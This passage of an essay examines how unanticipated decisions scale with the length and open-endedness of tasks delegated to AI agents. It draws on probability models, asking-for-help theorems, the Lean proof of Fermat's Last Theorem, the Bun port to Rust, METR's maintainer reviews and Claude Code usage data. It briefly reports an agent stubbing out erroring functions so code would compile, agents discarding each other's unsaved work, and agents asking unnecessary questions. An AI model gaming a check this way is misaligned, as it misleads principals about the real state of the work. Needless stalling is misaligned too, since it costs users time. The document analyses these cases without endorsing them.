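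Unanticipated decisions can also make a task longer. Suppose two charities commission the same donation system, each expecting it to take two months. One finishes on time. The other discovers in week five that its old records use three incompatible numbering schemes, and needs six months. The second project took longer because it had more unanticipated decisions. To tell whether length causes such decisions or results from them, an investigator would have to compare jobs of similar size and complexity by the duration planned before work began. Recording each question as it arose, and whether the original instructions answered it, would be better still.

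Even a clean result of that kind would need care when applied to AI agents. Laws, prices and staff can change during a two-year human project, but they have little time to change while an AI agent completes forty hours of human work in an afternoon. The questions the agent faces therefore come mainly from the material itself.

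## How fast unanticipated decisions can multiply with length

If an agent's questions come mainly from the material it works on, their number depends on how quickly it reaches new material and how much of that material resembles what it has already seen. In simple models, the chance that a forty-hour job contains a consequential unanticipated decision ranges from about a third to near certainty under different assumptions, each plausible for some task.

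### A steady rate

The simplest assumption is that decisions of each kind arise at the same rate in every hour of work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a job brings three decision points an hour, 20% of them are unanticipated, and 10% of the unanticipated ones are consequential. That gives 3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06 consequential unanticipated decisions an hour, or about one every seventeen hours.

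The expected number of such decisions grows in proportion to task length. For a task of *T* hours, it is 0.06*T*, which gives 0.06 for the charity's one-hour chart, 0.48 for the eight-hour database job and 2.4 for the forty-hour donation system.

If meeting one unanticipated decision doesn't change the chance of meeting another, the chance of meeting none in *T* hours is exp(−0.06*T*), where exp(*x*) means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. The chance of meeting at least one is therefore 1 − exp(−0.06*T*), which is about 6% in one hour, 38% in eight and 91% in forty.

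In this model, the fortieth hour is no riskier than the first. If the director split the donation system into forty one-hour tasks, each would have a 6% chance of containing an unanticipated decision, and the chance that at least one of them did would still be 91%.

The result is also very sensitive to the three inputs. Halving all of them divides the rate by eight and lowers the forty-hour figure to 26%, while doubling them multiplies the rate by eight and raises the figure for the one-hour chart to 38%.

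An agent won't necessarily get every consequential decision wrong. If it settles two thirds of them as the director would have, it makes wrong decisions at a rate of 0.02 an hour, and the chance of at least one in forty hours is 55%. The rate of 0.06 an hour includes decisions the agent gets right, so it is not a hazard rate of the sort that researchers fit to AI agents' results.

### When decisions repeat

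Once the director has explained what to do about J. Okafor and Joan Okafor, she may not have to be asked about the next pair of records like theirs. If later decisions repeat earlier kinds, the director only has to answer questions about new kinds, which may become rarer as the work goes on.

The number of distinct words in a text grows this way. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) gives Heaps' law as *V*(*N*) ≈ *CN*^η, where *N* is the number of words read so far, *V*(*N*) is the number of distinct words among them, *C* is a constant that depends on the text, and η is between 0 and 1. For English, η is often around 0.5, so a text four times as long has about twice as many distinct words. Ecologists find a similar curve when they record species in one place, because each further day of searching tends to add fewer new species.

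Suppose new kinds of consequential decision grow as 0.06*T*^0.5. The expected number is unchanged at one hour but falls from 2.4 to 0.38 at forty hours. The chance of at least one falls from 38% to 16% at eight hours, and from 91% to 32% at forty.

Some of this fall comes from setting the two models equal at one hour. If they were set equal at eight hours instead, the slower-growth model would give 66% at forty hours, and 16% rather than 6% at one hour. To estimate the risk of a long job, we therefore need a reliable count of unanticipated decisions for at least one task length, as well as knowing that growth slows.

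The number of distinct kinds grows more slowly when some kinds are much more common than others. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws are determined by the expansion* (2018) considers random draws in which the *R*-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to *R*^−α. With α = 2, the second most common kind is a quarter as frequent as the first, and the tenth is a hundredth as frequent. Common kinds appear early and rare ones later, so the number of distinct kinds grows roughly as the square root of the number of draws. According to the paper, observed frequencies are far from a pure power law, so the square root is at best an approximation.

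Random draws leave out the possibility that one question leads to another. If the director decides to keep lapsed donors in the new system, the agent may then have to ask whether they should get the newsletter, and then whose consent records to trust. Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, modelled this process with an urn of coloured balls:

1. Draw a ball at random and note its colour.
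2. Put it back with ρ more balls of the same colour, so that the colour becomes likelier to come up again.
3. If the colour has never come up before, also add ν + 1 balls in brand-new colours.

How fast the number of distinct colours grows depends on whether repetition (ρ) or triggering (ν) is stronger. If ν is smaller than ρ, the number grows as *N*^(ν/ρ), where *N* is the number of draws. With ρ = 4 and ν = 2, for example, the exponent is 0.5. If ν is larger than ρ, the number grows in proportion to *N*. It can't grow faster than that, because each draw reveals at most one new colour. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) compares this with Hoppe's urn, an older model in which new colours appear but don't trigger others. There, the number of colours grows only logarithmically, which is slower than any positive power of *N*.

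Tria and colleagues tested their predictions on words in texts, tags on websites, songs people listened to and edits to Wikipedia pages. The exponent was below one in all four, meaning that new items became less frequent as the sequence got longer. This makes it reasonable to guess that unanticipated decisions also become less frequent as a delegated task goes on, but the evidence is weak because finding a new song has little in common with finding a gap in instructions.

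The freelance conversations that Li and colleagues studied are closer to delegated tasks. Clients' added requirements clustered early in these jobs, and a power law that matched this pattern would have an exponent of about 0.27, a sharper slowdown than in the example. But the pattern only shows when clients added requirements within a job, so it doesn't tell us how the total differs between short and long jobs.

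In the same four data sets, Tria and colleagues also found that related events came closer together in time than they did after a random reshuffling, which casts doubt on the assumption of independence. If the charity's consequential decisions always came in batches of four, at the same overall rate of 0.06 an hour, the expected number in forty hours would still be 2.4, but the chance of meeting any would fall from 91% to 45%. More jobs would therefore involve no such decisions, and the rest would involve several at once.

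A principal could estimate the growth from records of the work. *STADS* (2018) takes the statistics that ecologists developed to predict how many new species further sampling would find and applies them to software testing, where a program generates test inputs and each kind of behaviour counts as a species. The Good–Turing estimator gives the chance that the next input belongs to an unseen species by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the number of inputs so far. If an agent has read 1,000 donor records and 12 kinds of question have come up exactly once, there is roughly a 1.2% chance that the next record will raise a new kind, so the next hundred records should raise about one.

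*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how to extrapolate from this figure to further tests. The extrapolation is reasonable for ten thousand donor records in random order, but it would work badly for the whole donation system. An agent that spends thirty hours on records and then starts on card payments has no sample of questions about card payments. The extrapolation also requires the agent to notice and log each question.

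Repetition can reduce the number of questions without reducing the damage. If an agent answers the first question about duplicates wrongly, without asking the user, it will repeat the mistake in every similar record.

### When parts interact

The number of unanticipated decisions could also grow faster than task length. Suppose the donation system retries a failed card payment three times and emails the donor whenever a payment fails. Each rule is sensible alone, but together they mean that a donor whose card has expired gets four emails about one payment, one for the first attempt and one for each retry. Whether to send all four is a decision that arises only when the two rules are combined.

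A system with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, because each part can pair with *n* − 1 others and multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice. A fivefold increase in parts, from eight to forty, therefore raises the number of pairs almost twenty-eightfold, from 28 to 780.

Suppose each hour of work adds one part, and each pair of parts adds an expected 0.001 consequential unanticipated decisions to the steady 0.06 an hour. The pairs raise the chance of at least one such decision slightly, from 38% to 40% at eight hours and from 91% to 96% at forty. They contribute more decisions than the parts only once the system has more than 121 parts. If each pair adds 0.01 decisions instead, the pairs contribute more after 13 parts, and by forty hours they account for 7.8 expected decisions against 2.4 from the parts. Both per-pair rates are invented, like the earlier inputs, but they show that,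 depending on the rate, accelerating growth may hardly matter at the task lengths a principal cares about or may dominate early.

Most systems probably have far fewer interacting pairs than the formula allows. For example, the rule about who may see bank details has little to do with the rule for merging addresses. If each part interacts with only three others, forty parts have 60 interacting pairs rather than 780, and the number of pairs grows in proportion to the number of parts. Good engineers divide systems up partly to limit these interactions.

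Pairs of parts that interact awkwardly also take time to sort out. Task length means the time a skilled human would need, so a system with hundreds of awkward interactions is a longer task than one with the same number of parts and few such interactions. The number of unanticipated decisions may therefore grow with the square of the number of parts but closer to linearly with hours.

### Decisions met and contingencies covered

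When people say that decisions multiply, they sometimes mean that the number of possible paths through a job grows. Suppose a job contains ten two-way forks, each depending on something the agent finds out, such as whether the old database uses one numbering scheme or several. Any run of the job passes through ten forks, but there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible paths. Each further fork adds one decision to the run and doubles the number of paths.

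The agent faces ten decisions, not 1,024. The larger number matters only to someone writing instructions for every case in advance, and only if the right response at one fork depends on what happened at others. Otherwise, ten rules are enough, one for each fork.

In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues describe a programming assistant they built on roughly this assumption. Before it writes code, Aporia asks the programmer yes/no questions, such as whether a conference website should hide reviewers' names from authors. They treat decisions as "atomic, generally orthogonal choices", meaning that the programmer can mostly answer each one separately, so ten answers pick out one of 1,024 possible designs. But after studying 14 programmers, they also concluded that early questions need to be combined with ways to reconcile and revise decisions later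 in development, which suggests that the answers are not always separate.

If a task involves ten successive decisions with two options each, and every answer leads to a different next question, someone writing instructions in advance has to cover 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 possible decisions, of which the agent will face ten. A principal who is available during the work needs to answer only those ten.

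The writer can do better by covering only the likely paths. Suppose each fork goes as expected 90% of the time, independently of the others. With ten forks, the path with no surprises has a 35% chance. Only 56 of the 1,024 paths have at most two surprises, but covering them handles 93% of runs, so advance planning works well. With forty forks, there are more than a trillion paths, and the same policy would cover 821 of them and handle only 22% of runs. A longer job may therefore make advance instructions much less adequate even if the agent meets decisions at the same rate.

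### Longer and shorter specifications

The steady rate of 0.06 depends on a specification that covers more decision points as the job gets longer. If 20% of decision points are unanticipated at every length, the specification must cover the other 80%, either by settling them or by knowingly leaving them to the agent. On average, that is 2.4 of the 3 decision points in a one-hour job and 96 of the 120 in a forty-hour job. The director therefore has to write more for a longer job, or write more general rules.

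If the specification instead stays fixed, covering the same 2.4 decision points however long the job is, the expected number of consequential unanticipated decisions becomes 0.1 × (3*T* − 2.4), or 0.3*T* − 0.24. This number still grows linearly with length, but once the agent has used up the instructions, it grows five times as fast as in the previous case.

| Assumption | Expected number after *T* hours | Chance of at least one: 1 hour | 8 hours | 40 hours |
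|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rate; specification lengthens with the task | 0.06*T* | 6% | 38% | 91% |
| Only new kinds count, exponent 0.5 | 0.06*T*^0.5 | 6% | 16% | 32% |
| Steady rate plus 0.001 for each pair of parts | 0.06*T* + 0.0005*T*(*T* − 1) | 6% | 40% | 96% |
| Specification stays fixed | 0.3*T* − 0.24 | 6% | 88% | over 99.9% |

The director could in principle keep the chance at 6% for a job of any length, but for the donation system that would require a specification covering all but 0.6 of the expected 120 decision points, which few principals would attempt.

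Real instructions can be very short compared with the work. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 programming tasks in unfamiliar code, each task's author writes the instructions as a ticket. The median ticket has 148 words, while the median reference solution changes 471 lines across 4.5 files. AI agents take a median of 33 to 166 steps per run, depending on the model.

This doesn't show that the tickets leave hundreds of questions open, because the existing code and ordinary programming habits settle many of them. A single sentence, such as "merge records only if the dates of birth match", can also cover ten thousand cases. The medians also don't show whether larger changes have longer tickets, which we would need to know to choose between the rows of the table.

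### How often an agent would have to ask

In the models so far, the agent works alone. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that can consult someone, and asked whether it could stay safe over a long run while asking less and less often. Their model has *T* steps, where *T* now counts steps rather than hours:

1. The agent sees a situation, written *x*.
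2. It either acts or asks a mentor.
3. If it asks, the mentor says what the mentor would do in that situation, and that is the action taken.
4. The step has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which means any irreparable harm. The agent never sees this probability.

The chance of getting through a whole run is the product of the chances of getting through each step, so even small risks matter. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

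The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe minus the agent's chance. A regret near 0 means the agent is about as safe as the mentor, and a regret near 1 means the mentor would almost certainly have avoided a catastrophe that the agent almost certainly causes. Plaut and colleagues want the regret to approach 0 as runs get longer. They also want the number of questions to grow more slowly than *T*, so that the share of steps on which the agent asks approaches 0.

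The agent needs to apply old answers to new situations, so the paper assumes *local generalisation*, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If the agent in situation *x* copies the mentor's action from situation *x*′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from what the mentor's own action in *x* would give by at most *L* times the distance between *x* and *x*′. A larger *L* means that advice can become less reliable more quickly as situations differ. With *L* = 0.1 and two situations 0.02 apart, the difference is at most 0.002.

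Their first theorem is negative. Whatever method an agent uses, if its questions grow more slowly than *T*, there are environments in which its expected regret approaches 1. The proof constructs such an environment:

1. Situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, drawn at random, and there are two possible actions.
2. The line has many equal sections. In each, one action is completely safe and the other slightly dangerous, and a coin toss decides which is which.
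3. An answer in one section reveals nothing about the others, so an agent in a section where it has never asked can only guess.

There have to be many more sections than questions, so that the agent spends most of its time guessing, but the number of sections must also be much smaller than *T*, because local generalisation makes a wrong guess less dangerous as the sections get narrower. Suppose there are a million steps, 100 questions and 10,000 sections, with *L* = 1. At least 99% of the sections never get a question, and the agent guesses wrongly about 495,000 times, at an average risk of 0.0025% each time. Its chance of getting through the run is about four in a million, compared with 100% for the mentor.

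The theorem shows that similarity between neighbouring situations isn't enough to make long runs safe. If each stretch of work can raise questions whose answers are unrelated to earlier answers, the agent has to keep asking at a rate that doesn't fall toward zero. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that every agent that stops asking will cause a disaster.

Their second theorem gives a positive result when the mentor's policy for making decisions belongs to a set of policies that the agent knows, and this set is simple enough to learn from in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. Specifically, the set must have either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with situations that aren't too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many combinations of answers the policies can produce. A rule such as "merge two records if their similarity score is above some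 threshold" is simple in this sense, because every answer narrows down where the threshold could be.

The theorem's proof uses an algorithm that gives each possible policy a weight. To keep the number of mistakes small, it queries the mentor at occasional random steps and lowers the weight of policies that disagreed with the mentor. To limit the harm from each mistake, it also queries the mentor whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier queried situation in which the mentor chose the action it now proposes. The agent therefore acts alone only in familiar situations. Both the regret and the share of steps with queries then approach 0 as *T* grows.

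The number of questions per step may approach zero very slowly. If it takes *n* numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the number of questions over *T* steps grows roughly as *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)). For a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, that is about 100,000 questions when *n* = 1 and about 720,000 when *n* = 10. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also do useful work where some actions are irreversible. Its exponent is a little lower, which gives about 530,000 questions when *n* = 10. The paper describes its bounds as "only barely sublinear" when *n* is large.

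### Which assumptions hold for delegated work

In the donation system, the director can act as the mentor by answering questions. But in the model, the mentor is always available, and the only burden of asking is the number of questions. The director has other work and may need to read the same files as the agent to know the answer.

The mentor's policy also has to stay fixed. A director who forms a view about bequests only on seeing the chart doesn't have a fixed policy, because the director would have answered differently, or not at all, a day earlier. A change in the law is less of a problem if the description of the situation includes the date.

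Local generalisation is plausible for most donor records, but it depends on what counts as similar. Samuel Reed and his son of the same name have almost identical records, and merging them would be a mistake. The assumption holds only if the distance measure gives enough weight to something that separates them, such as date of birth. Plaut and colleagues accept in the 2025 paper that their algorithm relies on computing distances perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

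The assumption of a known and learnable set of policies probably holds for only some parts of real tasks. It's reasonable for a threshold for merging records, but much less so for what the trustees would find tactless in a letter to a widow, because neither the agent nor the director could list the possible policies.

Delegation fits well with the assumption that the agent never sees how safe its actions were, because the director's objections usually come after the work is finished. The focus on irreparable harm fits only part of the job, such as emailing four thousand lapsed donors, because the charity can redo other work, such as a chart.

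The results are more pessimistic than they need to be because the agent in both papers starts with no knowledge and learns only from the mentor's answers. A language model already knows a great deal about how people keep records, and Plaut and colleagues note in the later paper that starting with existing data could improve their bounds significantly.

The most serious mismatch is probably the length of the run. Both theorems describe what happens as *T* grows without limit, while the agents in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* took a median of at most 166 steps. With 166 steps and *n* = 1, the 2024 formula gives about 70 questions, again leaving out constants, so the agent would ask at more than two in five steps. The predicted decline in the rate of questions has hardly begun by the end of a job that short. A charity that used the same agent for years and kept a record of the director's answers would come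 closer to the long run that the theorems describe, provided the director didn't change too many of those answers.

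## Length and open-endedness compared

The longer of the charity's three jobs are also more open-ended. The forty-hour donation system takes more work than the one-hour chart, and its specification omits more of what the director would want. If the agent meets more unanticipated decisions while building the system, either difference could be the reason. To separate them, we need long tasks that are not open-ended and short tasks that are.

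Here, a task is *closed* if its specification states nearly everything that would make the result good, and *open* if it omits much of that. Open tasks involve unanticipated decisions almost by definition, unless the principal knowingly leaves the choices to the agent. Length has no such connection by definition, so the claim that longer tasks involve more unanticipated decisions needs evidence.

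### A theorem with a fixed statement

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalised a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic reports that the run took 11 days and proved about 30,300 intermediate theorems, of which the final proof uses about 29,500. Mathematicians had expected the formalisation to take years, so the task is much longer when measured in human time.

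The specification was tiny. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, humans wrote no mathematics and no Lean code except a one-line statement of the theorem. But that line, together with Lean's rules, was enough to decide whether the agents had succeeded. The team checked the result in several steps:

1. During the run, a shared platform checked each theorem separately, taking for granted the theorems it depended on.
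2. Afterwards, the team rebuilt everything as a single project. The build would fail if the final theorem relied on any assumption beyond Lean's three standard axioms.
3. A program called a comparator confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the statement in a reference file. Without this step, a valid proof of a slightly different theorem could have passed.
4. A second, independently written checker accepted the whole proof. Checkers can have bugs, as Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows for Lean itself.

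The agents still had to make a huge number of choices, such as how to word an intermediate theorem or which route to take when one got stuck. But the team had knowingly left the mathematics to them, and any valid proof would do. The length of the task therefore led to many more decisions, but few that the team would have objected to.

The closed criterion also limited the harm from bad choices. The agents wrote their own intermediate statements, and several were false, but other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one agent approved a false statement, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. If both had missed it, the mistake would have wasted time, but Lean would not have accepted a proof of it. By contrast, the database gives no error when an agent wrongly merges two donors.

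Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who started the project, occasionally sent instructions during the run, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". These affected the order of the work but not what would count as success.

People intervened much more substantially before the successful run than during it. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, adds that the agents duplicated work. The team then switched to Prove2Me, a platform built by Peng's group. It keeps a shared graph linking each theorem to the theorems its proof depends on, so agents can see what remains to be proved and search for results to reuse. The successful run also used new software to coordinate the agents, so comparing it with the early attempts doesn't isolate the graph's effect.

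These failures show that even a closed task can fail because of its length. But the agents lost track of their progress, which is a different problem from a gap in the specification. They knew what they had to prove, and a better shared record fixed the problem without anyone having to clarify the goal.

The one-line statement made the task closed only for someone who wanted just a proof of the theorem. About two weeks after the run, somebody asked Claude what might keep its proof out of Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. Claude answered that people could not read the proof as mathematics, and that it proved famous theorems only in the special cases it needed. Roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated a statement from another file word for word. After an update to Lean and Mathlib, 19% of the proof files had to be repaired individually.

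Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he compiled Anthropic's code, ran the standard checking tool on it, and thought it extremely unlikely that the agents had cheated. But his grant also commits him to contributing foundational number theory to Mathlib and building a document that lets people explore the modern proof. The same one-line instruction would have left out much of what he needed for his project. Whether a task is open-ended therefore depends on what the principal wants as well as on the instructions.

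### A program with an existing version

Most delegated work has no theorem to prove, but sometimes an existing product can serve as the specification. Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to move Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, so this is an insider's account.

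The old program had 535,496 lines of Zig, and an agent could read an old function to find out what the new one should do. Bun's tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run on both versions. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, calls this a crucial enabling factor, because the tests could show whether the new program behaved like the old one. On Linux, the tests made almost 1.4 million individual checks.

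But the old code did not determine every decision in the translation. Rust requires programmers to state how long some data stays in memory, which the Zig code often left implicit. Sumner foresaw this problem, so before the main work began, he spent about three hours discussing translation rules with Claude, then had agents propose and review an answer for each field in the program's data structures.

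Sumner did not foresee how Claude would interpret "let's get all the crates to compile" (crates are Rust's units of code). Claude replaced functions that contained errors with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing. An engineer might do this as a temporary step, so the instruction arguably left open whether it was acceptable. He told the reviewing agents to reject workarounds that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

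One old test checked that Bun would report an error instead of crashing when given a file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The new version needed less memory to read the file and did so successfully, so it failed the test. Taken literally, "keep the old behaviour" would mean preserving the limit, but probably nobody ever wanted the limit for its own sake.

After the agents had passed every test, users and developers found 19 regressions, or things that no longer worked. In one case, an agent had used a temporary value of 64 where the old program allowed blocks of up to 2,048 entries. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached the new limit. This was an error rather than an unanticipated decision, because the old code determined the right answer. But it shows that 1.4 million checks can still leave parts of a specification untested.

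Sumner also monitored the work for most of the 11 days, reading outputs and changing the agents' instructions. The port is therefore good evidence that a long task can have few open questions about its goal, but not that agents can complete such a task unattended. The port and the Fermat proof are successes that Anthropic or its employees chose to publish, and both had unusually good tests, so they show that long, closed tasks exist but not that such tasks are common.

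### Long batches of similar items

A task can also be long because it repeats, like typing paper donation forms into a spreadsheet.

The nearest case in the Bun port was the translation of 1,448 files under one set of rules. Sumner first tried the process on three files. A trial that small is likely to reveal common questions but miss rare ones. If a question arises in half of all files, independently from file to file, it has an 88% chance of appearing in the trial. A question that arises in one file in 500 has only a 0.6% chance of appearing in the trial, but a 94% chance of appearing somewhere in the full batch.

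The first problem in the full run came from agents sharing one copy of the code, not from any particular file. Within about two minutes, they were running commands that set aside or discarded each other's unsaved changes. Sumner banned those commands, and the work resumed. The larger batch had raised a new question, but he had to answer it only once for all 1,448 files.

### Short tasks that leave a lot unstated

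Suppose the charity has finished its annual report, and the director tells an agent, "Write the summary." This might take a skilled person only half an hour, but before writing the first sentence, the agent has to decide who will read the summary, how long it should be and what readers will use it for. Trustees deciding whether to repeat the winter appeal need to know that it lost money. Donors would probably rather read about what their gifts paid for, so a good summary for one group could be useless to the other.

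Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, used a similar example in 2025 to explain why AI had not automated many tasks that take people less than an hour. Most emails are quick to write, but an AI replying to an email about a possible job may not know whether the recipient wants the job or when they are free to talk. Access to a calendar would show when they are free. Finding out whether they want the job is harder, because they may not have decided yet. The examples come from one person's inbox and don't show how often such gaps occur, but they do show that a short task can have serious gaps.

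### Passing the tests and missing the point

If unstated wishes matter in short tasks, agents should sometimes pass a stated test and still disappoint the principal. METR (2026) examined this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests AI models' fixes to real problems in open-source software. METR had four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, review 296 AI-written fixes for three projects. Most of these fixes had already passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had previously accepted, and were not told which fixes were written by humans and which by AI.

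The maintainers accepted 68% of the human fixes. METR treated this as a measure of how much reviewers' decisions vary and divided the models' acceptance rates by it, so a model with 34% acceptance would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were about 24 percentage points lower than their pass rates on the automated tests, and METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the model fixes that passed the tests.

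That figure probably overstates how often the agents missed unstated wishes. The maintainers could reject a fix for poor code quality, breaking other code, or failing to solve the problem. Only poor code quality is a fairly clear case of an unstated standard. The Decoder points out that many of the rejected fixes had basic functional errors. In those cases the agent had not done what the task asked, and the tests were too weak to catch it.

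METR thinks that better prompting could resolve many of the quality problems, as we would expect if the agents lacked information about the projects' standards. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may differ for current models.

These jobs were small, with human-written fixes that changed about 17 lines on average, so an agent can pass the tests and fail the review even in a short run. But METR did not report whether the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions widens for longer jobs, so the study doesn't rule out an additional effect of length.

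The 68% figure also suggests that a principal may not have one fixed set of wishes. Maintainers rejected almost a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted. Even work that followed a perfect description of what one maintainer wanted might not have satisfied another.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built around such standards for Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write 150 tasks, with descriptions about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, a comparable benchmark. The agent has to work out the maintainer's intent from these descriptions, general guidelines and the existing code.

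In one task, a maintainer asked for a new function to handle all warning messages. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the others directly. Users would see the same text, but if a programmer later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. The maintainer's instruction arguably covered the later lines too, so a strict reader could call this a violation of the instruction rather than a decision the instruction left open.

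Lu and colleagues made FrontierCode's tasks harder by adding quality criteria instead of requiring larger changes. They report that agents do worse on it than on DeepSWE, even though DeepSWE's solutions are larger. This is some of the most direct evidence that unstated standards can matter more than the size of a job, although Cognition was assessing its own benchmark and the two sets of tasks probably differ in other ways. At the launch in June 2026, the best model scored 51.8% on the full set. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0, so that score is from an older version.

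The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, including several rounds of review. Specifying an ordinary task would take less work, because a benchmark has to judge many different solutions fairly and resist cheating. Even so, few directors would spend a day specifying a summary that takes half an hour to write.

### What remains of the premise

The cases fit into a two-by-two table:

| | Closed task | Open task |
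|---|---|---|
| Short | A bar chart of gifts from June to August, by month, without bequests. The agent meets few decisions that the director would care about. | "Write the summary", or a small software fix that must meet unwritten standards. The agent can meet several consequential gaps almost at once. |
| Long | The Fermat proof, for a principal who wants only the theorem; most of the Bun port; ten thousand identical forms. There may be many choices, but few that the principal did not settle or knowingly leave open. | The charity's donation system. The agent is likely to meet further gaps as it reaches new parts of the job. |

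In the earlier steady-rate model, length mainly affects the number of decision points, and open-endedness mainly affects the share of them that are both unanticipated and consequential. With that model's invented rates, the forty-hour donation system has an expected 2.4 such decisions. If the half-hour task "write the summary" has six decision points and the director has overlooked three that matter, it has more such decisions than the donation system. The Fermat proof had thousands of decision points, but almost none of them were both unanticipated and consequential.

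If two tasks are equally open-ended, whether the longer one contains more unanticipated decisions depends on how we measure open-endedness. If their specifications omit the same total amount of what matters, the longer task has no obvious reason to contain more. If they omit the same share, the longer task will usually contain more, provided the extra hours bring new kinds of decision. Adding card payments to a donor database brings new kinds of decision, but typing more forms doesn't.

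Longer tasks therefore contain more unanticipated decisions, provided that the additional work is new in kind and the specifications leave the same share of decision points unsettled. None of these studies varied length and open-endedness independently, so they don't show how large that increase is. A director who writes one paragraph for the chart and one for the donation system leaves a larger share of the donation system's decisions unsettled, and much of the difference between the two jobs may come from that.

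## What records of AI agents in use show

Logs of AI coding agents cover a lot of ordinary work, and they record how often an agent stops to ask a question and how often its user interrupts or corrects it. An unanticipated decision can cause any of these events, but so can a missing password or a bug, so the logs are indirect evidence on whether longer tasks contain more unanticipated decisions.

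### How often Claude asks

Anthropic compared 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by the complexity of the user's goal. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more on complex tasks, but the increase was less steep. Cosmic, a software company that summarised the findings, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted by the user.

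We would expect this pattern if unanticipated decisions grew with task length, but complexity isn't the same as length. Anthropic gives editing a line of code as an example of minimal complexity and writing a compiler as an example of high complexity. Writing the compiler takes longer, but it also involves harder choices. A task can also be long but simple, such as typing ten thousand donation forms, or short but complex, such as tracking down one strange bug.

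The number of questions in a task also depends on how many turns it takes. If Claude asks in 15% of turns, it asks three questions on average in a task of twenty turns, and 0.15 in a task that the user hands over in a single prompt. The rate per turn can rise even if decisions don't become more frequent, because a turn on a complex task may contain more work. If Claude had a 1% chance of stopping to ask at each action, it would ask in about 5% of turns with five actions and 11% of turns with twelve. The doubling that Anthropic found is therefore compatible with a steady, rising or falling rate of decisions per hour.

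Anthropic also had Claude classify why it had stopped. The most common reasons were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Does this suggest an unanticipated decision? |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | Often, unless the user had planned to choose at that point |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Rarely. Claude needs a fact, such as an error message |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Usually |
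| To request credentials or access | 12% | Rarely. A missing password leaves nothing to choose |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Sometimes. The instructions may not say whether Claude may delete a file |

Only 13% of stops clearly come from gaps in the instructions, or 48% if every choice of approaches is counted too. These percentages pool simple and complex tasks, so the extra questions on complex tasks could come from vague requests or from Claude needing more test results.

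People also interrupt for mixed reasons. The most common, at 32% of interruptions, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. Missing context may point to a gap in the instructions, but a correction may only mean that Claude made a mistake. In another 17%, people interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. They changed requirements midway in only 5%.

The number of questions Claude asks doesn't show how often it needed to ask. Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, so the count partly reflects that training. Anthropic also warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The count also misses cases where Claude fills a gap without asking. Experiments that remove information from instructions can test whether agents ask when they should.

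Product design may also affect how often Claude asks questions. Claude Code has a Plan Mode, in which Claude works out a plan before changing code, and Anthropic lists it as a possible influence. If people turn on Plan Mode mainly for difficult work, some of the extra questions on complex tasks come from the feature.

Finally, Claude made the classifications. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that if researchers require Claude to make a judgement about every conversation, it will make one even when the conversation contains almost no evidence. In its hypothetical example, Claude is asked for each user's attitude to running and decides that someone who wants book recommendations must prefer sitting down. In the February study, Anthropic reduced this risk by letting Claude answer that something was not inferable, but privacy rules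 prevented its researchers from reading the underlying sessions to check Claude's answers.

### Who makes the decisions

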